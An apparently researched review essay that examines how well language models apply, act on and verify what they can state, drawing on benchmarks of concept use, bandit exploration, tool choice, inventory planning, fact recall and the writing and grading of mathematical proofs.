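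They also suggest that the method could rank models without any outside test questions, because its scores correlated with those on MMLU-Pro. But the correlation was only 0.361, so one set of scores accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the other, which is too little for a reliable ranking. Each model was tested on questions it wrote itself, so a model that writes harder questions gets a harder test. This may be why o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o and Claude, a result that surprised the researchers.

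The paraphrases provide cleaner evidence, because they don't depend on the answer key. Each question came in four wordings, and the consistency score was

consistency = 1 − (number of different answers − 1) / 4

so every additional answer costs 0.25. Claude averaged 0.97, or about one extra answer for every eight questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.85, or about six for every ten. Mostly, then, these models gave the same answer however the question was worded. That counts against the idea that they only react to familiar phrases, though it leaves open whether the answers were right.

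### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from repeating the potemkin benchmark on current models. Mancoridis and colleagues made their data public, so repeating it would be easy, but newer models may have seen the examples in training. A good repeat would need new examples, a group of people who take the same test, and only requests that can be fulfilled.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a variant of the incoherence test in which a model lists properties of a concept and later judges whether the concept reliably has all of them. A single doubtful property is enough for a "no", so a "no" could again mean either that the model's concept is muddled or that it judged the list strictly.

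*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below" and "center", with coloured-grid puzzles like those of LeGris and colleagues. The best of the open models it tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the puzzles. Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, solved 10.5 percent. The models often applied a rule correctly to some grids and not to others, though occasional slips would produce some of this inconsistency. These models are far from the strongest of 2026, so the results are better evidence of how fast models improve than of how well the best ones now perform.

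*Beyond Prediction* (October 2026) found the opposite gap, in which models applied a concept better than they defined it. The models saw examples of an invented concept. Each example had seven or eight attributes, but the concept depended on only a few of them. The models then classified new examples and stated the rule. Their classifications were substantially more accurate than their stated rules would have produced. Those rules tended to include nearly every attribute, and so excluded cases that the models had classified correctly. The models did better still when the researchers told them the correct rule, so they had no general difficulty following an explicit one.

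These models can use a concept they can't explain, like the violin maker who can't say what he feels for in the wood. GPT-4o, with its ABAB poem, could define the concept but not use it. One difference between the two experiments is that a haiku or a sunk cost has a stock definition, while an invented concept has none. If that is why the gap reverses, the high scores for definitions in the potemkin benchmark are largely due to the choice of famous concepts. A researcher could test this by running all four of the benchmark's tasks on concepts that nobody has written about.

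## Models that state the right method and do not carry it out

A model that defines a rhyme scheme and then picks a word that doesn't rhyme may have failed to identify what the definition required in that line. Researchers use the term "knowing–doing gap" for a different failure, in which the model works out what to do in a given case, writes it down, and then does something else. This is more puzzling than misusing a concept, because the model has already got from the general rule to the particular case.

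### Computing the best option and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the gap with a simple game in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several coloured buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. A player who keeps pressing the button that has paid best so far may miss a better one they have never tried.

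A standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so it is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed. A button with no presses gets an infinite score, which means that the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

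The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down this rule, compute the scores and choose accordingly. It played 64 games. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the button that should have had it, even if it made small arithmetic errors. They called a choice optimal if it was the button with the highest score, and greedy if it was instead the best of the buttons the model had already tried.

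The model reasoned correctly 87 percent of the time, but in those cases it made the optimal choice only 21 percent of the time and a greedy choice 58 percent of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89 percent for correct reasoning and 64 percent for greedy choices.) In one game, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the other buttons infinity, and wrote that it would explore the other buttons later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

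These definitions narrow the result. Once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, so a choice can be greedy only while some button is still untried. Every greedy choice after correct reasoning was therefore a failure to press a new button, and "knowing" on those turns meant little more than writing that an untried button scores infinity. A model that settles on green early in a game can repeat the same failure dozens of times, so the 3,200 choices are far from independent. The experiment gives strong evidence of one persistent failure, but it doesn't show that the model fails to act on most of its conclusions.

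Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models played the game and wrote out their reasoning, and the training made them more likely to repeat outputs that had led to high payouts. Both lost less money afterwards, and the share of the ten buttons that the smaller one tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share tried from 50 to 70 percent. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing–doing gap, but they report the counts of correct reasoning and greedy choices only for the 27-billion model, which did not get this training. The smaller models may have learned to follow their calculations or may just have picked up a habit of pressing new buttons.

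Two other results suggest that the models mainly had trouble exploring. When the researchers made the 27-billion model try every button at the start of each game, it played almost as well as the upper confidence bound rule. And a model trained only on the rule's choices, with no written calculations, did about as well as one trained on both. In this game, at least, a model could learn to act well without stating the method.

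All three Gemma models are small by current standards, and none is a reasoning model.

### How far the gap has moved

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested whether 18 more recent and mostly much larger models use outside tools, such as a weather service, when they need them. In one condition, a model only listed the tools a task required. In the other, it did the task and could choose which tools to use. Some tasks needed a tool for every part, some needed none, and some were mixed, such as asking for the capital of France and today's weather there.

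The researchers took the share of tasks where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks where every part needs a tool, the difference was 42.6 percentage points for Qwen3-235B without a thinking stage and 2.0 for the version with one. The table gives the shares behind these figures and some from mixed tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Both right | Judged right, acted wrong | Judged wrong, acted right | Both wrong |
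|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | All parts need tools | 53% | 44% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | All parts need tools | 92% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | Mixed | 2% | 4% | 13% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | Mixed | 8% | 74% | 1% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mixed | 14% | 57% | 1% | 28% |

The improvement in the first two rows is real, since the thinking version nearly always judged and acted correctly. In mixed tasks, the same model seldom acted against a correct judgement, but only because it seldom judged correctly. GPT-5 judged correctly far more often, so there were far more cases where it could act against a correct judgement.

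GPT-5's 74 percent also looks worse than it is. The model used the right tools on only 9 percent of mixed tasks but completed 63 percent of them, so most of its successes involved tool choices that the benchmark counts as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking often answered correctly that a task needed no tool but used one when doing the task, and it passed 96 percent of those tasks. Using an unnecessary tool wastes time and money, but a person who knows a word and still looks it up hasn't failed to understand it. The models also gave their judgements and did the tasks in separate conditions, so a model that acted against its judgement wasn't breaking a plan it had just written down.

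In medicine, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, found smaller gaps. They tested nine models on 2,005 cancer treatment decisions based on clinical guidelines and published cases. In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of the decisions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final answer was incorrect. These are shares of all decisions, while the 58 percent for Gemma is a share of only the turns on which its reasoning was correct. The best model got only 37 percent of the guideline decisions right, so in many cases a model may never have found the correct step.

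Part of the gap came from cautious models that listed two or three acceptable treatments, including the correct one, and then asked for more information instead of choosing one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it chose more readily, though often wrongly. A program found these cases by searching the reasoning text for the correct step, but a model can list the correct treatment among several without knowing which one is correct. So some of what Zhang and colleagues call a failure to act on knowledge is probably ordinary uncertainty.

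### What the gap costs

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simulation to measure how much better a well-informed player would have done than the model, which a wrong final action alone doesn't show. The model places orders for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six things it can't see directly, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, affect costs, and it has to infer them from noisy weekly reports. Each week it places an order and writes down what it believes is happening.

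Deb and Krishnan compared each model with two computer programs. One follows a fixed ordering rule and ignores all warning signs. The other, the reference player, sees the same reports as the model, calculates how likely each hidden problem is, and picks the cheapest response on average across about 200 simulated futures. A model's skill is

skill = (cost of fixed rule − cost of model) / (cost of fixed rule − cost of reference player)

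so 0 means no better than ignoring the signs and 1 means as good as the reference player. In one run the fixed rule cost $9,101, the reference player $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude a skill of 0.26.

All four models named between 84 and 88 percent of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began. But their average skill was 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the last two would have saved money if they had ignored all the warnings they read correctly.

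The models ordered both too little and too much. When the port was congested, Claude stopped ordering by sea because it already had 104 units on the way, although many of them were stuck in the congestion it had diagnosed. Its shelves stayed empty for four weeks. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek ordered 80 units on top of the 117 already in transit, with customers buying about 20 a week.

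Neither model acted against what it had said it should do. Claude argued that more orders would be excessive, and ordered nothing. It had identified the problem but chosen the wrong response. The reference player also had an advantage, because it knew the true probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models got only a general description. That could explain why models scored below 1, but it is a weaker explanation for scores below 0. GPT-5.4 came closer to a true knowing–doing gap. It often named a spike in freight prices, but in 87 percent of the runs with a spike it never used the free option to lock in its shipping rate.

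### Success without a correct account of the causes

Models also show the opposite pattern, where they do something well but can't say what made the difference. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simple machines whose rules are fully known. In one example, a program manages proposed changes to software. On the first day, a change passes its tests and a reviewer approves it, so the program moves it to a review stage. On the second day, the tests fail and nobody approves the change, and the program puts it on hold.

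In the simulation task, a model gets the machine's rules and a series of inputs, and has to work out each output and new state. In the causal task, it sees what happened and has to name the smallest set of inputs needed for a given output. On the first day, both the passing tests and the approval were needed. On the second day, neither input mattered, because the review stage always leads to a hold.

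The models simulated 75 to 96 percent of steps correctly. But on steps where at least one input had been necessary, they named all the necessary inputs and no others only 21 to 33 percent of the time. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 96 percent on simulation and 32 percent on naming the necessary inputs. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83 and 33 percent.

Finding causes takes more work than simulating, because a model has to check what would have happened with other inputs. If a model simulated ten alternatives and got each one right 96 percent of the time, it would get all ten right about 66 percent of the time. That is still twice R1's score, so the extra work alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

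Another experiment by Holzer and colleagues suggests that some models weren't checking alternatives at all. When the researchers hid three quarters of the machine's rules, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning fell from 80 to 32 percent on simulation, but only from 24 to 21 percent on causes. It usually copied the whole condition attached to a step, which is correct whenever every input in the condition mattered.

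Chacón Sartori's model chose better than it explained in one task and explained better than it chose in the other. He suggests that the difference depends on how much of the cause a model can observe. In the first task, a program's running time gives little information about what happened inside the processor, so a model can succeed with familiar tricks and misidentify why they work. In the second, training a neural network produces measurements that make a diagnosis easier, but a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that a remedy is available. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

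### Slips and missing understanding

People who understand long division still make mistakes when they do it, such as forgetting to carry a digit or copying a 7 as a 1. Psychologists call this a slip, an error in which the person had the right plan but carried it out wrongly. A model that states the right method and then gets the answer wrong may have made the same kind of error.

Slips and misunderstandings leave different patterns of errors. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and its slips are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability

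pⁿ

A model that carries out each step correctly 99 percent of the time would complete a ten-step calculation 90 percent of the time but a hundred-step one only 37 percent of the time, so slips are more likely in longer tasks. They also tend to occur in different places when the model tries again, so taking the most common answer from several attempts removes many of them. A misunderstanding produces the same wrong answer each time, and it affects a certain kind of problem, even a short one.

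Gemma's turn with the green button contains both random-looking and systematic errors. It calculated scores of 1.17 and 1.47 when both should have been about 1.6, which looks like careless arithmetic and did no harm. But then it chose 1.47 over infinity. Comparing two numbers is the easiest step in the procedure, and the model repeatedly made the same kind of wrong choice. The errors in TempoBench were also mostly of one kind. When models without a reasoning stage got the causes wrong, more than 94 percent of their errors were lists with too many inputs. Random errors would have left inputs out about as often as they added them.

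A systematic error doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. Someone who means to drive to the shops on a Saturday but heads to the office out of habit has made a predictable error, yet they still know what day it is. Gemma may have had a similarly strong habit of repeating choices that had brought high rewards. But the driver will agree at once that they went the wrong way, while Gemma explained why green deserved another try. This makes an ordinary slip less likely, though Gemma could have produced the explanation simply because it had already chosen green.

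To tell whether a model's errors are slips, habits or failures to understand the rule, a researcher could give it short and long versions of the same problem, repeat each several times, and then point out the conflict between its calculation and its choice. If the errors disappear on short problems, they were probably slips. If they remain but the model reliably corrects them once the conflict is pointed out, a habit is the better explanation. If it still can't say which choice the rule requires, it probably never understood the rule.

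### When a model can run code

Many current models can write and run a program, which prevents most arithmetic errors. In the button game, a few lines of code could compute every score and return the highest, leaving no separate step in which the model could favor green. The model could still ignore the result or never write the program. The version of Qwen3 without a thinking stage nearly always judged correctly when it needed a tool, but failed to act correctly on that judgement in 44 percent of the tasks.

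If a model can run a working program for long division and still gives wrong answers, the fault is probably in how it set up the problem or used the result, rather than in careless arithmetic. A correct program is also usually better evidence of understanding than a correct paragraph, because anyone can test it on new cases. For long division it is still weak evidence, because programs for long division are as common in training data as explanations of it. A program that finds which inputs are necessary for an unfamiliar machine's output would be more informative. It would have to change the inputs, run the machine again and check whether the output changed. A model that could write this without a template would have a fair idea of what it means for an input to be necessary.

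## Producing good answers and recognising them

A model that writes a program can run it to see whether it works. A summary, a basketball score or a mathematical argument usually can't be tested this way, so someone has to judge whether it is right. If a model can write a good answer but can't recognise one, it seems to lack something that a person who wrote the same answer would have.

Teachers test recognition partly because multiple-choice papers are quick to mark but, more importantly, because it can reveal gaps that a student's own work avoids. A student writing a haiku can stick to words whose syllables are easy to count, but when judging haiku has to deal with whatever poems the teacher picked, including some with mistakes the student would never have made. For people, recognition is also usually easier than production, since writing takes skill on top of understanding. Plenty of readers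 know a good sonnet when they see one but couldn't write one. Teachers therefore expect good writers to be decent judges.

Some experiments find that models produce answers better than they recognise them, and others find the opposite.

### The paradox of 2023

*The Generative AI Paradox* states its hypothesis about a task t as a formula:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

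Here g is how well a person or model produces answers, u is how well they do on a test of understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. If a person produces answers as well as a model, the person should do clearly better on the test. The formula compares models with people, so it can be true of a model that recognises answers better than it produces them, as long as people recognise them better still.

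The researchers tested understanding in two ways, one of which was to have models choose the right answer from a set of options. For this test they used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and logical inference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose answers and also wrote their own, which crowd workers judged. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. This was true of both models on 7 datasets.

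The researchers then varied the wrong options in a test where GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of an article. It was right every time when the other summaries were about something else, but 19 percent of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People were about equally accurate in both cases. GPT-4 made most of its mistakes on long, difficult texts like these.

In the other test, models answered questions about text they had written. For example, a model wrote an article to fit a given summary, then had to pick the summary that fitted the article. In another case, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. The models often got such questions wrong, and they made more mistakes than people who read the same texts.

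The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The researchers never had people write texts and then answer questions about them. They assumed that people would nearly always answer correctly, which is plausible for a paragraph someone has just written. In the choosing test, the human score for producing answers came from the answers already in the datasets, and crowd workers did the choosing. The hypothesis is about people who produce answers at a certain level, but nobody measured whether the people who wrote good answers were also good at choosing them.

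Style may also have helped the models. When raters compared GPT-4's answers with human ones, they often preferred GPT-4's, citing their length, elegance and amount of information. They liked the human answers for being brief. Both kinds of answer scored high for correctness, but if the same preferences influenced those scores, part of the models' lead in producing answers came from style.

The two tasks also differed in difficulty. Raters accepted any good summary, but the multiple-choice version had only one right answer, and the researchers could make it as hard as they liked by writing wrong options that were more like the right one. A person who writes good summaries might also struggle to choose between two that differ in one detail.

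### Agreeing with one's own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves like this. Their measure, generator–validator consistency, is the share of cases in which a model's check of an answer agrees with what it was asked to produce.

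Li and colleagues asked a model for a correct and an incorrect answer to each arithmetic question, and the model then had to approve only the correct one. If they had only asked it whether its answer was correct, a model that approved everything would have scored 100 percent. In another task, the model rewrote a sentence to be funnier and then had to say which version was funnier, with the two shown in random order. In both tasks, guessing gives a score of about 50 percent.

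When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it agreed with them 75.8 percent of the time on average over five tasks. The rate was 95 percent on factual questions, 76 percent on addition and subtraction, and 62 percent on a puzzle in which it had to change one number in an equation such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to reach a new total. As with the incoherence test of Mancoridis and colleagues, we can't tell from a contradiction whether the model wrote the answer badly or checked it badly.

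A model can also learn to agree with itself without becoming much more accurate. Li and colleagues further trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on cases in which its checks had agreed with its answers. Its consistency rose from 60 to 93 percent, but the accuracy of its checks improved by only about 6 percent and the quality of its answers by 16 percent.

Consistency is harder to define when many answers are right. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that valid answers compete for probability when a model writes, but not when it checks. A model might approve a thousand haiku about rain but have only a tiny chance of writing any particular one. The paper's definition counts that model as consistent unless it sometimes writes a haiku that it would reject.

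### Picking the best of several attempts

Developers have a practical interest in recognition. If a model can tell which of its answers are good, they can have it answer many times, keep the best answers and train it on those. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-[In]Correct*, tested whether models can do this. A model answered each question several times and then picked the answer it thought best. Its score for the task was

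difference = score of the chosen answer − score of a randomly picked answer

A positive difference means that the model does better by choosing. The experiment covered 14 models and four kinds of task: school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis that models are no better at choosing than at producing, and could not reject it in 54 of 56 tests.

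This doesn't prove the hypothesis. A statistical test of this kind keeps its starting assumption unless the data would be surprising if it were true, so a small advantage can easily go unnoticed. Here the advantage could hardly be anything but small. When answers are simply right or wrong, choosing makes no difference on a question where the attempts are all right or all wrong, so

difference = m × (c − r)

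where m is the share of questions with both right and wrong attempts, c is how often the model picks a right one in those cases, and r is how often a random pick would be right. Suppose m is 5 percent, r is 50 percent and the model picks a right answer 60 percent of the time. It chooses better than chance, but the difference is only half a point. With the 1,319 mathematics problems in the experiment, a test would miss that advantage about two times out of three.

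The published figures suggest that the stronger models are slightly better at choosing answers than at producing them. GPT-3.5 scored higher at choosing on all four tasks, and GPT-4 did so on all three tasks it took, though in mathematics it scored only 94.3 percent at choosing against 93.6 percent at producing. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the difference tended to grow with a model's ability. They also found that it depends heavily on the wrong answers among the choices. When they replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with the answers to other questions, the model did far better at choosing than at producing.

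Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a definition for research on self-improvement. A model answers a question many times and rates each answer, and the researchers keep only the answers it rates highly:

gap = average score of the kept answers − average score of all answers

For example, if 64 of a model's 128 answers are right, and 45 of the 60 answers it keeps are right, its accuracy rises from 50 to 75 percent, a gap of 25 points. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room for improvement, which gives a relative gap of 0.5 here. A model that is already right 98 percent of the time can gain at most two points, and its remaining mistakes are probably hard to spot.

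The smallest models showed no positive gap with nearly any way of rating answers. But when models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap in mathematics grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train them. This fits the trend Jiang and colleagues noticed. Most models gained nothing by rating their own answers when the task was to look up facts or to solve puzzles beyond their abilities.

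A positive gap in this sense means that a model's ratings contain some information about which answers are right. It doesn't mean that the model checks answers more accurately than it produces them. A model that always answered correctly and judged perfectly would have a gap of zero.

### Facts that a model recognises before it can recall them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of generation–verification gap. A factual gap arises when you can recognise a fact but couldn't have recalled it, as with a name on a list. A computational gap arises when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. A reader who admires Shakespeare but can't write like him has an aesthetic gap. The computational gap depends on the problem and would exist for any solver with limited time. The factual gap depends on what a model has learned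 and how it retrieves that knowledge, so researchers can study this gap by controlling what the model reads.

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the sentences alone. At each stage of training, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the correct cure and to reject a wrong one. A model that always said yes would get only half of the yes-or-no questions right.

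Every model learned to verify the invented facts before it could produce them. For a while, a model could reliably tell the right cure from a wrong one but almost never named the cure when asked. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never closed for one of the smaller models. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined slowly and then levelled off.

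The researchers also changed some facts, training a model that had learned one cure for a disease on sentences that named a different one. When asked for the cure, the model gave the new answer, but when asked to check each cure, it accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the fact that the new training included no statement that the old answer was wrong. A disease can have two cures, so accepting both isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is for facts that allow only one answer, such as who holds an office now.

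To see whether large commercial models behave similarly, the researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about events from 2002 to 2024. People write a great deal about the S&P 500 share index, less about the scores of individual NBA basketball games, and very little about old lottery numbers. The models could both produce and verify the best-known facts, could verify but often not produce those in between, and could do neither with the most obscure. Adding more written reasoning did not close the gap between verifying and producing.

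For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones, so it got 84 percent of the checks right. The correction for guessing that Mancoridis and colleagues used lowers that figure to about 68 percent, which reduces the gap between recognising scores and producing them from 34 points to 18. Partial knowledge may explain part of the remaining gap. A model that remembers only that the home team won easily can't state the score, but it can reject any score in which the home team lost.

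The researchers used an American pop chart, where only one song holds each rank in a given week, to look for the multi-verse state in these models. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held the rank a week earlier or later than to reject another top-ten song. The effect faded as the gap grew to five weeks. This resembles the accepted old cures, though simply mixing up dates would produce the same pattern.

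None of this shows much about understanding. A person with an ordinary memory may recognise the score of an old basketball game without being able to recall it, and we wouldn't say that they fail to understand the game.

### One right answer, many, or all of them

The experiments disagree partly because they define success at producing answers differently. In the 2023 summary task, a model could write any of a vast number of acceptable summaries, whereas the basketball task had only one right score. Producing a good answer is much easier when almost anything sensible will do, and recognising one is much harder when someone has designed the wrong options to deceive.

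A model may also have to produce every right answer. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and simple rules, such as that a word must contain a double letter. The models judged the words one at a time in one version of the task and listed all the words that fitted the rule in the other. The researchers scored both versions from 0 to 1, with penalties for leaving out right words and including wrong ones. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

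Models that listed words badly could still specify the rule. When the researchers asked them to write it as a short program, the programs picked out the right words almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.99, yet the same models failed to produce the list in one go. For a newer model, GPT-5.1, written reasoning reduced the gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have come to understand double letters in the few seconds it spent reasoning, so its worse lists without reasoning were probably not due to a failure to understand the rule.

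The gap was harder to close when the task had no compact rule. Chen and colleagues had models write tests to check whether programs did what their descriptions required. Models that were good at judging individual programs wrote tests that accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs, because the tests required things the descriptions never mentioned. More reasoning helped one model write better tests but did not help GPT-5.1.

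### Writing proofs and judging them

Mathematical proofs are hard for a model both to write and to judge. Writing one takes an idea and a series of steps without gaps. When judging a proof, the model has to follow someone else's steps and notice if any are missing, and a bad proof by a language model usually reads as smoothly as a good one.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested both. For writing, they used 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of the exams that doctoral students take. For judging, they used 888 proofs that models had written and experts had marked. A model that accepts everything gets all the valid proofs right, so they combined a model's two success rates:

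score = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of valid proofs it accepts and b is the share of invalid proofs it rejects. Accepting everything gives 0, and tossing a coin gives 50. The table shows five of the eleven entries in July 2026, with writing scores for the undergraduate problems. The last column counts a verdict only if the model's reasons also matched the experts'.

| Model | Writing | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Judging, verdict only | Judging, with reasons |
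|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

GPT-5.5 was the best at writing proofs, and at judging them when only the verdict counted. When the reasons for the verdict also counted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best judge, but only by 0.2 points. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the second-best undergraduate proofs but accepted 62 percent of the invalid proofs it read. gpt-oss-120b accepted about the same share, though it could write only a third as many proofs as Claude Opus 4.8.

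Requiring correct reasons as well as correct verdicts lowered the models' scores for judging proofs by 9 points on average. The models had correctly rejected many proofs while missing the actual error or objecting to something harmless, so a correct rejection does not by itself show that a model understands what is wrong with a proof.

When GPT-5.5's own proofs failed, it had most often misread the problem or started with the wrong approach. Steps that didn't follow were less common, and incomplete arguments were rare. Yet these two kinds of error made up nearly 90 percent of those it overlooked in other models' proofs. So it was much better at avoiding some kinds of error than at noticing them. It could also be too strict, and rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always over an omission or a choice of notation that a mathematician would accept.

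Writing and judging scores are still not directly comparable, because the researchers selected difficult proofs for judging. They kept proofs on which a smaller model gave different verdicts when asked repeatedly, so obviously bad proofs are rare. They also scored the writing with an automatic judge, which they had trained on expert annotations but which still makes mistakes.

Kong and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing writing and judging on the same 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more of the invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order in both. The correlation with the combined judging score was only 0.21, mainly because some good writers, including GPT-5.5, also rejected many valid proofs. Among these models, the ability to write proofs was therefore fairly closely related to the ability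 to find mistakes in them, but the models differed in how severely they judged.

### Experts and newer models

Other studies confirm that models tend to grade leniently. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than a thousand hours grading proofs that models had written for 272 university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that some models reward persuasive writing.

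Experts don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. They measured agreement on the grades using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, with larger disagreements counting more heavily. Two human experts scored 0.76. Models given a reference solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70, and the best model without these aids reached 0.53. The experts presumably used the marking scheme too, so it is fairer to compare their 0.76 with the little under 0.70 that models reached with the aids. That difference is modest, given that the study used only 48 solutions.

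A reference solution can make judging much easier than writing. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) asked models to prove 300 statements from recent papers in theoretical computer science. GPT 5.6 Pro succeeded on 68 percent and Claude Opus 5 on 33 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, judged each proof four times against the published one and accepted it if at least three verdicts were positive. It agreed with human experts on more than 90 percent of 100 test proofs, though that figure may be too high because the researchers appear to have tuned the judge's instructions on the same proofs. Comparing a proof with a correct one is also a different task from deciding unaided whether it works.

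The newest results come from *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026), which tested five models in November: Opus-5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol. The models had to decide whether two programs always do the same thing, then prove their answer in a format a computer can check. The programs were written in two languages the researchers had designed to be unfamiliar.

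Every model gave the right verdict on at least 66 percent of the 200 pairs, but all the pairs were equivalent, so a model could have scored 100 percent by always saying yes. The proofs were far more informative. Without help from the checker, 36 percent of the weakest model's proofs were acceptable, compared with 94 percent of the strongest model's.

One pair consisted of a program that draws a fractal and a faster version of it. Opus-5.5 correctly said that they were equivalent, but its plausible English argument included the false claim that two variables had the same values in both programs whenever the main loop began again. One program resets the variables at the end of each pass and the other at the start of the next, so in between, a variable can be 0 in one program and 5 in the other. When Opus had to write a checkable proof, it first left this part as an assumption, but after two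 rounds of revision it had supplied the correct relation and proved everything. The gap in its English explanation came from loose writing or incomplete work, and more effort fixed it.

The models also checked some of their own claims. They accepted only 27 (6.6 percent) of the 411 claims that an automatic solver had refuted, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62 percent of invalid proofs. These models are newer than Opus 4.8, but the tasks also differ a great deal. Each claim was short and precise, whereas a judge of a long proof has to find the bad step and often has to work out first what that step is supposed to mean.

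### What an outside check settles

Paparas and colleagues mention that an internal version of ChatGPT disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Models have since written proofs of long-standing open problems in languages such as Lean. A program checks every step of these proofs, so nobody has to rely on a model's judgement of them.

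Such a check settles whether the formal statement of the theorem is true. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, but that usually means reading one page rather than hundreds. A checked proof of an open problem also rules out the simplest form of recitation, because there was no existing proof to memorise.

A proof that passes a proof checker is better evidence that a model can produce proofs than that it can recognise correct ones. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 10,000 attempts it will almost certainly succeed at least once, and the checker will find the successful attempt even if the model would have rated it no higher than the failures. The success is still evidence of some mathematical knowledge, because a system with none would not succeed in any number of attempts that anyone could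 make.

The check may also hide how much of the reasoning the model did. In Wang and colleagues' proof format, a model can leave a claim as an assumption for an automatic solver to confirm. GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both produced accepted proofs for the same 146 pairs of programs. Assumptions covered about 7 percent of the program code in Sol's proofs and about 77 percent in Luna's. Both sets were valid, but the solver did most of the reasoning in Luna's.

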